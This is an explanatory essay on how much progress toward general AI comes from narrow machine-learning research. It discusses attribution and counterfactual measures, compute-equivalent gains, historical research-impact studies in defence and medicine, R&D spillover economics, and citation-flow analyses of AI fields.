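# How much progress toward general AI comes from research not aimed at it

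## What the question asks and how it can be measured

The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, first appeared in a paper about machine translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) tested it mainly by translating English into German and French. Companies have since used the design to build large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and can now hold a conversation or write software on almost any subject. Other ingredients of these models also began in work on a single job, such as recognising images or playing games.

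The share of progress toward general AI that came from research with other aims matters for policy. Some people who fear general AI want society to develop narrow AI instead, and some laws bind only the companies that train the largest models. If that share is large, either approach may slow general AI less than its supporters expect.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that performs well across most cognitive tasks, and today's large language models come closest to it. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores models separately on areas such as reasoning, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. Most studies of progress use a much cruder measure, such as the score on one broad test. Narrow research means machine-learning work whose stated purpose is one task or field, such as translation, medical imaging or weather forecasting.

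### Three tests of aim

Researchers do not label their papers "aimed at general AI", so anyone who wants to sort them has to infer the aim. The obvious clues are the problem a paper tests on, the body that paid for the work, and what the researchers said they hoped for.

The same paper can be classified differently depending on whether we judge it by its stated task, its ambition or the institution behind it. The Transformer paper's stated task is narrow. It reports results on two translation benchmarks and a side experiment on parsing English grammar. Its ambition is much broader, with plans to apply the design to other tasks and to images, audio and video, though it doesn't mention general intelligence. The institution is little help in classifying it, because all eight authors did the work at Google, which ran a translation service and also paid for open-ended research on neural networks.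 Task and institution can also conflict, as when a laboratory founded to build general AI publishes a paper about one board game.

A paper's stated task is the easiest test to apply, because a reader need only look at the experiments. But this test classes too many papers as not aimed at general AI, since nearly every machine-learning paper tests on some particular problem, even when the researchers care only about general methods. Ambition is closer to what "aimed at" ordinarily means, but a hopeful sentence in a conclusion is easy to write, so it is weak evidence of ambition.

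A distinction already used in the field seems to offer a way around the difficulty. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) contrasts methods-driven with application-driven research. Methods-driven researchers try to make an algorithm as general as possible, judge it on standard benchmarks by a few standard scores, and assume that more data helps. Application-driven researchers start from a real problem, let its users help decide what success means, and build knowledge of the subject into the method. Two tasks that a methods-driven researcher would treat as image classification can have different requirements in application-driven research. Someone mapping land cover from satellite pictures needs an algorithm efficient enough to run over huge areas, while an ecologist identifying animals in photographs may need to know how uncertain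 each identification is.

Whether research is methods-driven or application-driven is a separate question from whether it is aimed at general AI. The Transformer paper counts as methods-driven because it uses standard benchmarks and scores, but its stated task is narrow. A researcher can spend a career on methods-driven work, such as raising accuracy on a fixed collection of photographs, without any interest in general AI. Application-driven work sometimes produces methods that are useful elsewhere, as when other researchers used a technique for fluid-flow equations to study climate data and materials. Rolnick and colleagues, who want conferences and hiring committees to treat applied work better, claim that it feeds back into machine learning, and they support this claim with examples rather than counts.

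### Credit and consequence

The contribution of a body of research can mean its attribution share or its counterfactual effect. The attribution share is the fraction of measured progress credited to the research. The counterfactual effect is how much later or smaller the progress would have been if nobody had done the research.

Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls a hundredfold over some period. One idea accounts for a factor of 10, and everything else accounts for the other factor of 10. Because these factors multiply, analysts usually compare their logarithms. Log 10 divided by log 100 is one half, so the idea gets half the credit. Now suppose another team would have found the same idea a year later. Without the original paper, the field would have had a tenfold improvement instead of a hundredfold one for a year, and then caught up. The idea's attribution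 share stays at one half permanently, but the paper's counterfactual effect is to bring the improvement forward by a year. Five years later, that effect might be undetectable, unless having the idea a year earlier also sped up other work that built on it.

Conversely, an idea that accounts for a tiny share of the measured gain may be one that nobody else was close to finding.

Most published figures are attribution figures, which readers can easily mistake for estimates of what would have happened without the research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the introduction of the Transformer was worth almost two years of progress in algorithms, but the field would not necessarily have been two years behind without it. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer, name three other designs that tried to reduce step-by-step computation, so other people were also working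 on the problem. It is unknown whether any of those designs would soon have led to an equally good solution. Yet a government considering a restriction needs to know what would not happen, or would happen later, if the research stopped.

### Four kinds of evidence

The oldest approach is to take a finished system, list its components, find the work that introduced each one and ask what that work was for. Unlike the other methods, this produces a concrete list of parts. But the result depends on how far back the investigators look, and on whether they count a minor refinement as equal to something like the transistor. The list also doesn't show what engineers would have used if a part had been missing.

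Economists study this question through spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people or fields other than those it was done for. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) explains why AI should produce many of them. It argues that deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, may be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many sectors use, that prompts further invention in those sectors, and that itself improves quickly. Inventions in one sector then improve the core technology, which encourages invention in the others, and the sector that began the process can rarely collect the gains. For example, a translation company that devises a better network cannot easily charge a hospital that benefits from it. The argument draws on older work on technologies such as the electric motor and the microprocessor,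 and it does not estimate the size of the effect in AI.

Studies of research grants in other fields have estimated the size of spillovers. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) examined US Department of Energy grants to small firms. According to a technical appendix from the National Academies, the study matched the wording of the department's grant announcements to classes of patents, then compared states that add their own money to such grants with states that do not. For every patent that grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, many of them in technical areas far from the grant's target. Because the study compares more funding with less, it provides evidence on the counterfactual question, which a parts list cannot do. However, a patent count would miss much influential AI research, which appears as papers and free code.

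An easier method is to count how many references papers in one field make to papers in another, or what share of all references these make up, and treat the result as a sign of borrowed ideas. This can cover millions of papers. But citations show what researchers acknowledge, which is only a loose guide to what they used. Researchers cite out of courtesy and stop citing ideas that everyone takes for granted, and engineers at companies often publish nothing. Myers and Lanahan designed their method so that it would not need documented links such as citations.

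The last kind of evidence, the compute-equivalent gain, is specific to AI. It is how many times more computation an older method would need to match a newer method's performance. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. If an older method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and a newer one needs 2 × 10¹⁹ for the same result, the gain is 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain in the opposite direction. They take a model trained with computation C, add the improvement, and estimate the larger amount of computation, C′, that the unimproved method would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. The two calculations agree when an improvement helps equally at every scale, but differ when it helps more at larger scales, because they measure the gain at different scales.

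*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain in efficiency as a function of computation, f(C). It compares the Transformer with the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one step at a time and was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a lax target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The choice of baseline can matter even more. The paper's extrapolations suggest that a series of modern Transformers trained with ever more computation would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with a plainer Transformer, because their advantage over it stays at a factor of two.

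Credit is also harder to divide than in the half-and-half example above. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested singly, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Improvements overlap, so any division of credit among them depends on a convention for assigning the overlap.

The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues put the benefit of training a model on examples of people following instructions, and on ratings of its answers, at more than 3,900-fold for instruction-following and at zero on many other language benchmarks. Estimates for the field as a whole are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and their error bars range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.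 Compute-equivalent gain is still the best common unit available for comparing ideas, but a single figure means little without its scale, baseline and test.

### Computation, data and chips

Ideas are only one input to AI progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies computation, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors in past progress, and recent estimates of their contributions attribute a large part of it to computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best performers, computation explained 80–90% of performance. The computation used for the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over that period, while algorithmic progress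 shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Across all 809 models, most of them well below the frontier, computation explained only 32% of the variation.

Better data may contribute more to progress than changes to the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Much of that data was shaped by choices people made for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2019 collection, for example, consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.

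These figures understate the role of ideas, because they count the gains from an idea that lets a company use a thousand times more chips as gains from computation. Patel and Han argue that new model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, since training runs tend to break down or become too slow to be practical as they grow. The Transformer is an example, since its designers wanted a network whose work many processors could share.

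Nvidia and its competitors developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network is mostly arithmetic that divides up in the same way, so researchers borrowed the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with eight Nvidia GPUs. By then Nvidia was already designing chips for data centres, and AI has since become the main reason to build them, so work on games contributed mostly in the early years. Graphics engineering is not machine-learning research, so it falls outside the definition of narrow research. But anyone who counts every contribution not aimed at general AI has to include it, which makes the total much larger and much harder to measure.

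Searches of preprint archives and the web found no published estimate of the overall share of progress that came from research not aimed at general AI. Existing breakdowns sort progress by computation, data, shared algorithms and company, but not by purpose. Someone could build an estimate by labelling each idea with an aim and weighting it by its gain, but the result would depend on very few labels. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer with 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, measured in logarithms. They extrapolated that figure from small models, and it leaves out improvements in data. If it is roughly right, nearly three-quarters of those gains came from narrow research when papers are classified by their stated task. A reader who classifies papers by ambition could instead credit that whole share to research aimed at general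 AI by relabelling only the Transformer paper.

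## How the same question was studied in defence, medicine and energy research

In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried to find out what kind of research had improved its weapons. As with the Transformer, the label given to one invention, the transistor, could change the estimate, so the department had to decide what the physicists who invented it had been aiming at. The answer mattered for funding, because the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and some of that spending might have been unnecessary. One argument for cutting the budget was that the military could rely on research paid for by other bodies, such as the space agency NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. If enough of that research was useful to the military, the department would get much of what it needed for free.

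### Counting back from weapons

The department's answer was *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), which covered 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of mostly the department's own scientists and engineers looked in each system for science or technology that an earlier system for the same job had lacked. They asked each system's engineers where each new idea had come from, then traced it through the people and documents named until they reached the originator. Each idea, together with the work that first showed it was feasible, counted as one event. The teams had about three months per system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

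They then recorded what the people behind each event had been trying to do.

| What the researchers were working on | Share of events |
|---|---|
| A planned weapon or an advanced prototype | 41% |
| A weapon already in engineering development | 20% |
| Technology useful to many kinds of weapon | 27% |
| Technology for commercial customers | 3% |
| Science directed at a practical problem | about 9% |
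| Undirected science | 0.2% |

The top two rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 61 per cent of events were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. Writers usually quote 0.3 per cent for undirected science, meaning work done to extend knowledge with no assigned problem, but the final report's table gives 0.2. Either figure amounts to one or two of the 710 events.

The 61 per cent includes work aimed at any weapon, even if a different weapon ended up using it. The Air Force's Navaho missile needed guidance and engines well beyond what existed when the programme began, so the Air Force paid for several competing approaches to each. Navaho never entered service, yet Hindsight's teams kept finding its technology in other weapons. They believed that more than 80 per cent of all events had contributed to at least three applications besides the systems they studied. Navaho research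 resembles narrow AI research in that people did it for one product and other people used it in another. Hindsight counts this research as planned, but someone asking our question about a particular missile would count it as a spillover.

Spillovers from outside defence were much rarer. The department paid directly for 85 per cent of the events, defence contractors for another 9 per cent, and other companies and federal agencies for the remaining 6 per cent. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that these other American funders had spent about $6 billion on comparable research while the department spent its $10 billion. They would have paid for nearly 40 per cent of the events if events had been proportional to spending.

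This comparison is better than a share alone because it includes a baseline. If narrow research produced half of the techniques in a language model, that would be impressive if it had received a tenth of all AI research spending, but disappointing if it had received nine-tenths. But Hindsight's comparison probably understates what civilian research contributed. One reason is that the teams worked mostly for the department whose budget was in question. Another is that they recorded only what was new since the previous weapon, so they left out any civilian advance that both weapons used.

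### The transistor and the twenty-year window

Eight of the events came from the history of the transistor. Hindsight classed all eight as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, a company laboratory with obvious practical interests. This classification used the institutional test of aim from the previous section. The other tests might have led to a different classification, since some of the work concerned the basic physics of electrons in solids.

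Counting those eight events as undirected would raise the undirected share from 0.2 to about 1.3 per cent, but the main finding would still hold. In the efficiency figures of Gundlach and colleagues, relabelling the Transformer alone shifts nearly three-quarters of the total. This is because Gundlach and colleagues weighted each idea by its measured gain, while Hindsight gave every event the same weight, whether it was the transistor or a better way of welding aluminium for a gun carriage. A simple count is therefore less sensitive to any one label, but only because it ignores how much each idea mattered.

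The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering weighted the advances equally because markedly better weapons came from combining a hundred or more of them, each of which would have achieved little by itself. A transistor, for example, would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead storage batteries.

This is a fair objection to crediting a whole system to its most famous part, but it doesn't follow that the parts deserve equal credit. If several groups were close to a better capacitor but only one was close to a transistor, losing the transistor work would have caused a much longer delay. The report accepted equal weights only within a single weapon. It also conceded that basic science was comparatively valuable in the few cases where it was used in a weapon.

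A more serious problem is that the teams did not look back far enough. They generally traced technology back only to 1945, or to the date of the earlier weapon, and science to 1935 at the earliest. By their own figures, directed science took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. The cut-off therefore excluded more of the undirected work. It also excluded the theories that all the later work depended on. The report says that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events, and that nobody could draw valid conclusions from the study about the long-term value of undirected science.

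Tracing ideas also misses the training of the people who had them. The 23 universities that did most of the department's academic research awarded a quarter of American doctorates, but they had trained half of the doctorate-holders whom the teams identified as contributors. The department took this as a sign that its research money improved teaching, though the best universities could equally have attracted both the money and the students. Either way, a list of events leaves out what researchers learned while working on one problem and later used on another.

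Hindsight passed a test of consistency that later studies failed. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other. The larger set included about 90 per cent of the smaller one, and the teams' breakdowns by funder, type of laboratory and cost were essentially the same. Two teams following Hindsight's rules could therefore get the same answer, although any bias in the rules would affect both.

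### The National Science Foundation's reply

The NSF commissioned its own study, since its grants went largely to the kind of science that had scored 0.2 per cent. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. Its researchers traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, ferrites (magnetic ceramics), and matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived chemicals for study. They classed about 70 per cent of the key events as non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard to its use. Another 20 per cent was mission-oriented research, and 10 per cent was development and application.

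One agency put the contribution of research without a practical goal at 0.2 per cent, and another put it at 70 per cent. The usual explanation is that TRACES had no 20-year limit, and its own dates can be used to check how much this explains. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, about 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. For 100 events in TRACES's proportions, a 20-year limit would therefore leave 21 of the 70 non-mission events and about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones. If all 10 development events are recent enough to stay, the non-mission share is 21 out of 43, or just under half.

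The window therefore lowers the figure from 70 per cent to roughly 50, which leaves most of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of cases. TRACES looked at first-of-their-kind products and stopped when each one was introduced. Hindsight looked mainly at improved versions of existing weapons, and included the problems that engineers solved while building them. More than half of the events behind the Minuteman II missile happened after its development began. Studying a sea mine that improves on a wartime mine also leaves out the science that the first mine needed.

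The rest of the gap comes from how the two studies classified research. TRACES let the researchers on each innovation classify events by the motive behind the work. Hindsight treated work as directed if it belonged to a larger programme with a practical purpose. Work by a Bell Laboratories physicist who was curious about crystals could therefore count as non-mission under TRACES's definition and as directed under Hindsight's.

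The choice of cases matters at least as much for AI. Comparing this year's best language model with last year's would mostly show work by people trying to build better language models, just as comparing two Minuteman missiles mostly showed missile engineering. A study of what made language models possible would go back to translation and image recognition, and would give narrow research much more of the credit. Both would be correct answers to different questions, but the first would be more useful to a government deciding what to restrict next year.

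### Medicine's disputed 62 per cent

In *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, Greek and Greek (2010), who argue that it is not, say the medical dispute over basic research grew out of the Defense Department's study. The most influential contribution was *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, by the American medical researchers Comroe and Dripps (1976). They took ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease and, with the help of specialists, identified 529 articles essential to them. They judged that 41 per cent of these articles reported work that was not clinically oriented when it was done, and that 62 per cent reported basic research.

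The two percentages measure different things. Comroe and Dripps called an article clinically oriented if its authors showed even a passing interest in a medical problem, and basic if it investigated how something in the body works. Since 59 per cent of the articles were clinically oriented and 62 per cent were basic, at least 21 per cent must have been both. These articles studied mechanisms with a disease in mind, so in the terms of the previous section they had a medical ambition and a stated task that was not medical. The right figure for the share of medical progress that nobody was aiming for is therefore the 41 per cent of articles that were not clinically oriented, rather than the 62 per cent that were basic.

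In 1987 the medical editor Richard Smith argued that the study was itself unscientific and called for bigger and better studies. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the original study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that its published method was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

Grant and colleagues then devised another method. They surveyed experts to choose the five most important advances in the field, and used publication and citation databases to describe the research behind them. With a lag of about 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic. They warned against reading too much into this, because their method had significant limitations.

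The two studies covered different branches of medicine, and one had experts choose the key articles while the other searched databases. Either difference could have moved the result, so the lower range should not be treated as a correction of the 62 per cent. The failed replication does show that another team could not check the original figure. By then, people were already using it in arguments over budgets. British research councils raised basic research from 42 to 61 per cent of their civil research spending between 1991/92 and 1998/99. Grant and colleagues do not hold Comroe and Dripps directly responsible, but they note that people often cited the paper's arguments, sometimes without naming it, to support such increases.

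All these studies start from a success and work backwards, so they don't show how often similar research led nowhere. Studies can also start from the research and work forwards. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes what came of 101 articles that appeared in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983 and clearly promised a major medical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Five were licensed and one came into wide use.

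This is consistent with the backward studies. If there were enough basic findings, most medical advances could depend on basic research even if only one finding in a hundred led to an advance. But funders choosing between research programmes need the forward figure, as does anyone asking whether stopping a particular line of narrow AI research would slow general AI. The backward figure can be high even when stopping any one line would have almost no effect.

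### Measuring who is close enough to benefit

Economists looked at research spending rather than tracing individual ideas. They asked whether inventors do better when others working on related technology spend more on research, which required a measure of how closely related two inventors' work is.

Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, took it from the way each firm's patents were spread over technical fields. With two fields, let one laboratory put shares f₁ and f₂ of its effort into them and another put in g₁ and g₂. Their proximity is

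P = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / √[(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)]

The numerator is large when both laboratories do a lot of work in the same field. The denominator scales the result so that two laboratories with the same mix of fields score 1 and two with no field in common score 0.

Suppose the first laboratory puts 80 per cent of its effort into language and 20 per cent into images, while the second does the reverse. The top line is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each bracket in the bottom line is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the square root of their product is also 0.68. The proximity is 0.32 / 0.68, or 0.47. If the second laboratory spends $10 million, the first has $4.7 million of relevant outside research to draw on. Economists call the sum of these amounts over all other laboratories the spillover pool.

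Jaffe found that American firms got more patents from their own research when other firms working on similar technologies spent more on research. That spending also lowered the profits and market value of firms that did little research themselves. Outside research can supply useful ideas and also strengthen competitors, and a single figure for its overall effect combines the two.

The measure depends on where someone draws the boundaries between fields, a weakness that would matter a great deal in AI. If language and images counted as one field, the two laboratories above would score 1. If they counted as separate fields and each laboratory worked only on its main subject, the score would be 0, even if both laboratories used the same kind of neural network and read each other's papers. The proximity formula is based on the assumption that knowledge flows between people who work on similar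 things. If it sorted research by subject, it would miss flows such as the Transformer's move from translation into image recognition.

One laboratory's results can be correlated with its neighbours' spending even if none of them learned from the others. Laboratories in the same field often improve together because a new instrument or a faster chip, for instance, has made the field easier, and they may all spend more for the same reason. To separate this effect from learning between laboratories, economists need cases where some research received extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

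### Extra money by accident

Some states automatically add money when a local firm wins a Department of Energy grant. Myers and Lanahan used these additions to find differences in funding between topics that did not reflect how much the department valued them. Suppose the department awards ten grants of $150,000 on each of two topics it considers equally worth funding. If four winners on the first topic are in a state that adds 50 per cent to each grant, and no winners on the second are in a state that adds money, the first topic receives an extra $300,000, or 20 per cent.

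The study then compared the wording of grant announcements with patent classes, the categories into which patent offices sort inventions, to identify which inventions the extra money might have affected. An announcement about coatings for solar panels would score high against classes for solar cells, lower against those for coatings in general, and lower still against those for engines. The scores measured how close every grant topic was to every kind of invention.

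They could then see whether patents rose in the classes near a topic that had received a windfall, and in those further away. They counted patents by everyone, not only by the firms with grants, and looked at where the inventors lived. For each extra patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three. About 60 per cent of this spillover stayed in the United States, which works out to about 1.8 patents there and 1.2 abroad.

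The result would be unreliable if states had adopted their matching rules because they expected local firms to win grants on unusually promising topics. That seems unlikely, since the rules apply to whatever topics the federal government picks. The result also describes the effect of giving small firms somewhat more money, whereas closing an entire field could have a much larger effect per dollar, or a much smaller one if other researchers took up the work.

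*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used a similar element of chance in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees of specialists in an area of science rank the proposals, but the money comes from separate institutes, most of them responsible for particular diseases or organs. Each institute funds its proposals in order of rank until its budget runs out. Two proposals of the same quality can therefore get different results because one belongs to an institute with more money or weaker competition that year. As a result, some combinations of disease and scientific area get more funding than others by luck.

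Azoulay and colleagues traced NIH grants to the articles that acknowledged them, and then to the patents that cited those articles. They also linked grants to patents that drew on closely related articles, to capture influence that left no direct citation. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 additional patents by companies. Roughly half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address.

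That last figure is closer to the measure needed here than anything in Hindsight or TRACES, because it doesn't depend on guessing what scientists hoped for. An institute for one disease paid for the work, so the funder's purpose is on record, as is the purpose of the resulting invention. But the figure measures where a body of research led, while the question about general AI is where progress toward a goal came from. Finding the share of progress on heart disease that came from other institutes would require adding up what every other institute's spending contributed to it.

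The difference can be large. Let I be spending on research aimed at a goal and O be spending on research aimed at other things. Let s be the amount of progress toward the goal from an average dollar of O, relative to a dollar of I. If the contributions simply add up, the share of progress that comes from outside is

sO / (sO + I)

Outside research can produce half of a field's progress even if each outside dollar yields a hundredth as much progress as an inside dollar, as long as outside spending is 100 times larger. If it is 10 times larger, the outside share is about 9 per cent. The formula suggests that the outside share for general AI should shrink as companies spend more on general models, even if narrow research stays as useful as before. It is therefore risky to apply a share from 2017, when little money went to general AI, to the present.

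### What a comparable study of AI would need

To estimate s for AI, an economist would need narrow projects that received extra support by chance. These could come from a grant agency with a strict cut-off score, because projects just above the cut-off resemble those just below it, or from a public supercomputer whose time was allotted by lottery. The supported projects would also have to differ in subject or method, so that the economist could compare techniques that received extra support with those that did not.

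The outcome would be harder to measure, since patents miss much of AI research. A better measure would be whether developers of general models later adopted a technique, weighted by its compute-equivalent gain. Text comparison like Myers and Lanahan's could link a funded project to that technique.

Even then the study might find little, because such designs compare areas that received more funding with areas that received less. Myers and Lanahan could examine many patents in many classes. But only a few developers build the most capable models, they adopt a limited number of important techniques, and all of them can use a good idea as soon as someone posts it online. If an advance in translation helps every kind of AI equally, all areas improve together and the comparison shows no difference. This method is therefore least able to detect the broadest spillovers, which matter most for general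 AI.

The nearest existing study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), avoids the problem by looking at police surveillance video, which does not spread freely. It examines Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. A contract with a police agency often gives the company access to the agency's video, which it can use to train its software. Some agencies have far more cameras than others, so the amount of video varies between contracts.

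Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared companies that had won police contracts with each other, because such companies might have been growing anyway and any contract brings money and reputation. They measured how much a company's output of commercial software changed after a contract with an agency that had plenty of video, and compared this with the change after contracts with agencies that had little. Companies with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial AI software. Since both groups had government customers, this suggests that the data accounts for the difference.

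The police wanted to identify people on the street, and the companies turned what they gained into products for other buyers. This is good evidence that AI work done for one purpose can advance AI for another. However, the benefit came through data and trained software inside the company that held the contract, whereas the Transformer spread as a published idea that anyone could use. The software made for other buyers was also mostly narrow. Video of faces in a Chinese city helps a company sell face recognition to a bank or a shop, but the study did not test how much it would help anyone build a language model.

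## Citation flows into and out of AI research

Researchers usually cite the published ideas they use, such as the Transformer, so counting citations is an easy way to look for borrowing that doesn't appear in patent and grant records. Several groups have done this for AI.

### From references to a share

To build a citation-flow study, researchers collect a set of papers, assign each one to a field, and count the references from each field to every other. They can assign fields by the conference that published the paper, by software that uses titles and abstracts, or by hand. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 papers that make ten references each.

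| Citing papers | To language | To vision | To general methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (200 papers) | 1,200 | 100 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Vision (300 papers) | 100 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| General methods (500 papers) | 500 | 600 | 3,900 | 5,000 |

Of the 5,000 references in the general-methods papers, 500 go to language and 600 to vision. Together, these narrow fields receive 1,100 references, or 22 per cent of the total.

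These papers cite vision more often than language, but there are also more vision papers to cite. To correct for size, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compare each count with the number they would expect if researchers chose references at random:

E = (Nᵢ / N) × (Nⱼ / N) × C

Here Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the citing and cited fields, N is the total number of papers, and C is the total number of citations. For general methods citing language, E is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 1,000. The actual count is 500, so the ratio is 0.5. For general methods citing vision, E is 1,500 and the ratio is 0.4. General methods papers therefore cite language more than vision, relative to the size of each field. Both ratios are below 1, which is normal because researchers mostly cite their own field.

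Correcting for size does not fix wrong labels. Suppose 400 of the 3,900 references in the bottom right of the table go to a single paper, which presented a new kind of network and tested it on translation. Moving that paper to the language column would raise the narrow share from 22 to 30 per cent, even though the citations are the same.

### Whom language researchers cite

In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues applied the method to natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and includes machine translation. They linked about 77,000 papers from the field's online archive to a database of 209 million papers, which software had sorted into 23 broad fields with 86 per cent accuracy.

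The language papers made about 3.1 million citations and received about 1.85 million. At least part of this difference must come from incomplete records, because Wahle and colleagues found the same imbalance in all 23 fields, and every citation that one paper makes is a citation that another receives. The totals alone therefore do not show that language research draws on other fields more than they draw on it.

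The choice of papers can also reverse the balance between citations made and received. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers 114,090 papers from ten leading AI conferences, including two of the main ones for language. Those papers made 3.3 million citations and received 6.0 million. Leading conferences publish many of the papers that other researchers cite, so a sample limited to them will tend to receive more citations than it makes.

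The share of citations from language papers that went to computer science rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020. Among other fields, linguistics declined the most. Its share of the citations that went outside computer science fell from 60 per cent in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology rose. Linguistics therefore received less than 5 per cent of all citations from language papers in 2020.

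Wahle and colleagues corrected for field size by subtracting the share of citations that an average field gives to the same target. On this measure, language research cites computer science 74 percentage points more than average and psychology 5 points less, even though psychology is among the outside fields it cites most.

Language researchers also cite each other more. Papers from their own field made up 5 per cent of their citations in 1980, 20 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2020. Wahle and colleagues see this as growing insularity, though they accept that in 1980 the field was young and small and had few papers of its own to cite.

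These figures are good evidence that language researchers came to rely less on the study of language itself. They provide little evidence about narrow and general AI, because "computer science" covers general learning methods as well as narrow work on images or web search.

### Sixty years of AI papers

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, studied AI as a whole, using a Microsoft database of papers going back to 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The social sciences and other fields have not cited AI in proportion to its growing output.

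*evolution of AI*, a summary on the website of Iyad Rahwan, one of Frank's co-authors, also says that AI has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. This need not conflict with Wahle and colleagues' finding that psychology's share grew in language research, because they measured that share only among citations outside computer science, which were a shrinking part of the total.

Philosophy and psychology, like graphics engineering, are not narrow AI research, but they count if we include every contribution not aimed at general AI. The citations suggest both fields mattered more in the early decades, but don't show whether anything in a current model depends on them. A researcher in 1960 might have cited a philosopher to explain what thinking is, then written a program that used none of the philosopher's ideas.

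Companies have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank warns that social scientists are less likely to cite company papers and so may miss the social effects of new systems.

### Universities, companies and neighbouring fields

A paper's funder is one possible clue to its aim, so the rise of company research matters here. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,783 papers from three leading language conferences between 2000 and 2022, and identified the institutions behind about 467,000 of the works those papers cited.

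University papers received more than half of all citations throughout, including more than half of those from company papers. Their share rose until 2012. From 2013, as deep learning spread, the company share grew, and citations between company papers peaked in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. Papers written jointly by universities and companies now account for about 30 per cent of citations.

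This is reasonable evidence that companies drew on public research while developing the methods behind language models. It doesn't show that the public research was narrow or that the company research was general, because these figures count Google's translation engineers as industry and a professor working on general theories of learning as academia.

Li and colleagues compared five branches of AI, which is closer to the distinction needed, using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. Vision papers cite other vision papers 5.3 times as often as chance would predict, and language papers cite each other 4.6 times as often. Between branches, only vision papers citing machine-learning papers clearly exceed chance, at 1.1 times the expected rate. Machine-learning papers cite each of the other branches at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate.

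Vision and language researchers have also come to rely more on machine learning. The ratio rose from 0.8 to 1.3 for vision papers and from 0.6 to 1.1 for language papers. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that narrow research draws on general methods but contributes little to them.

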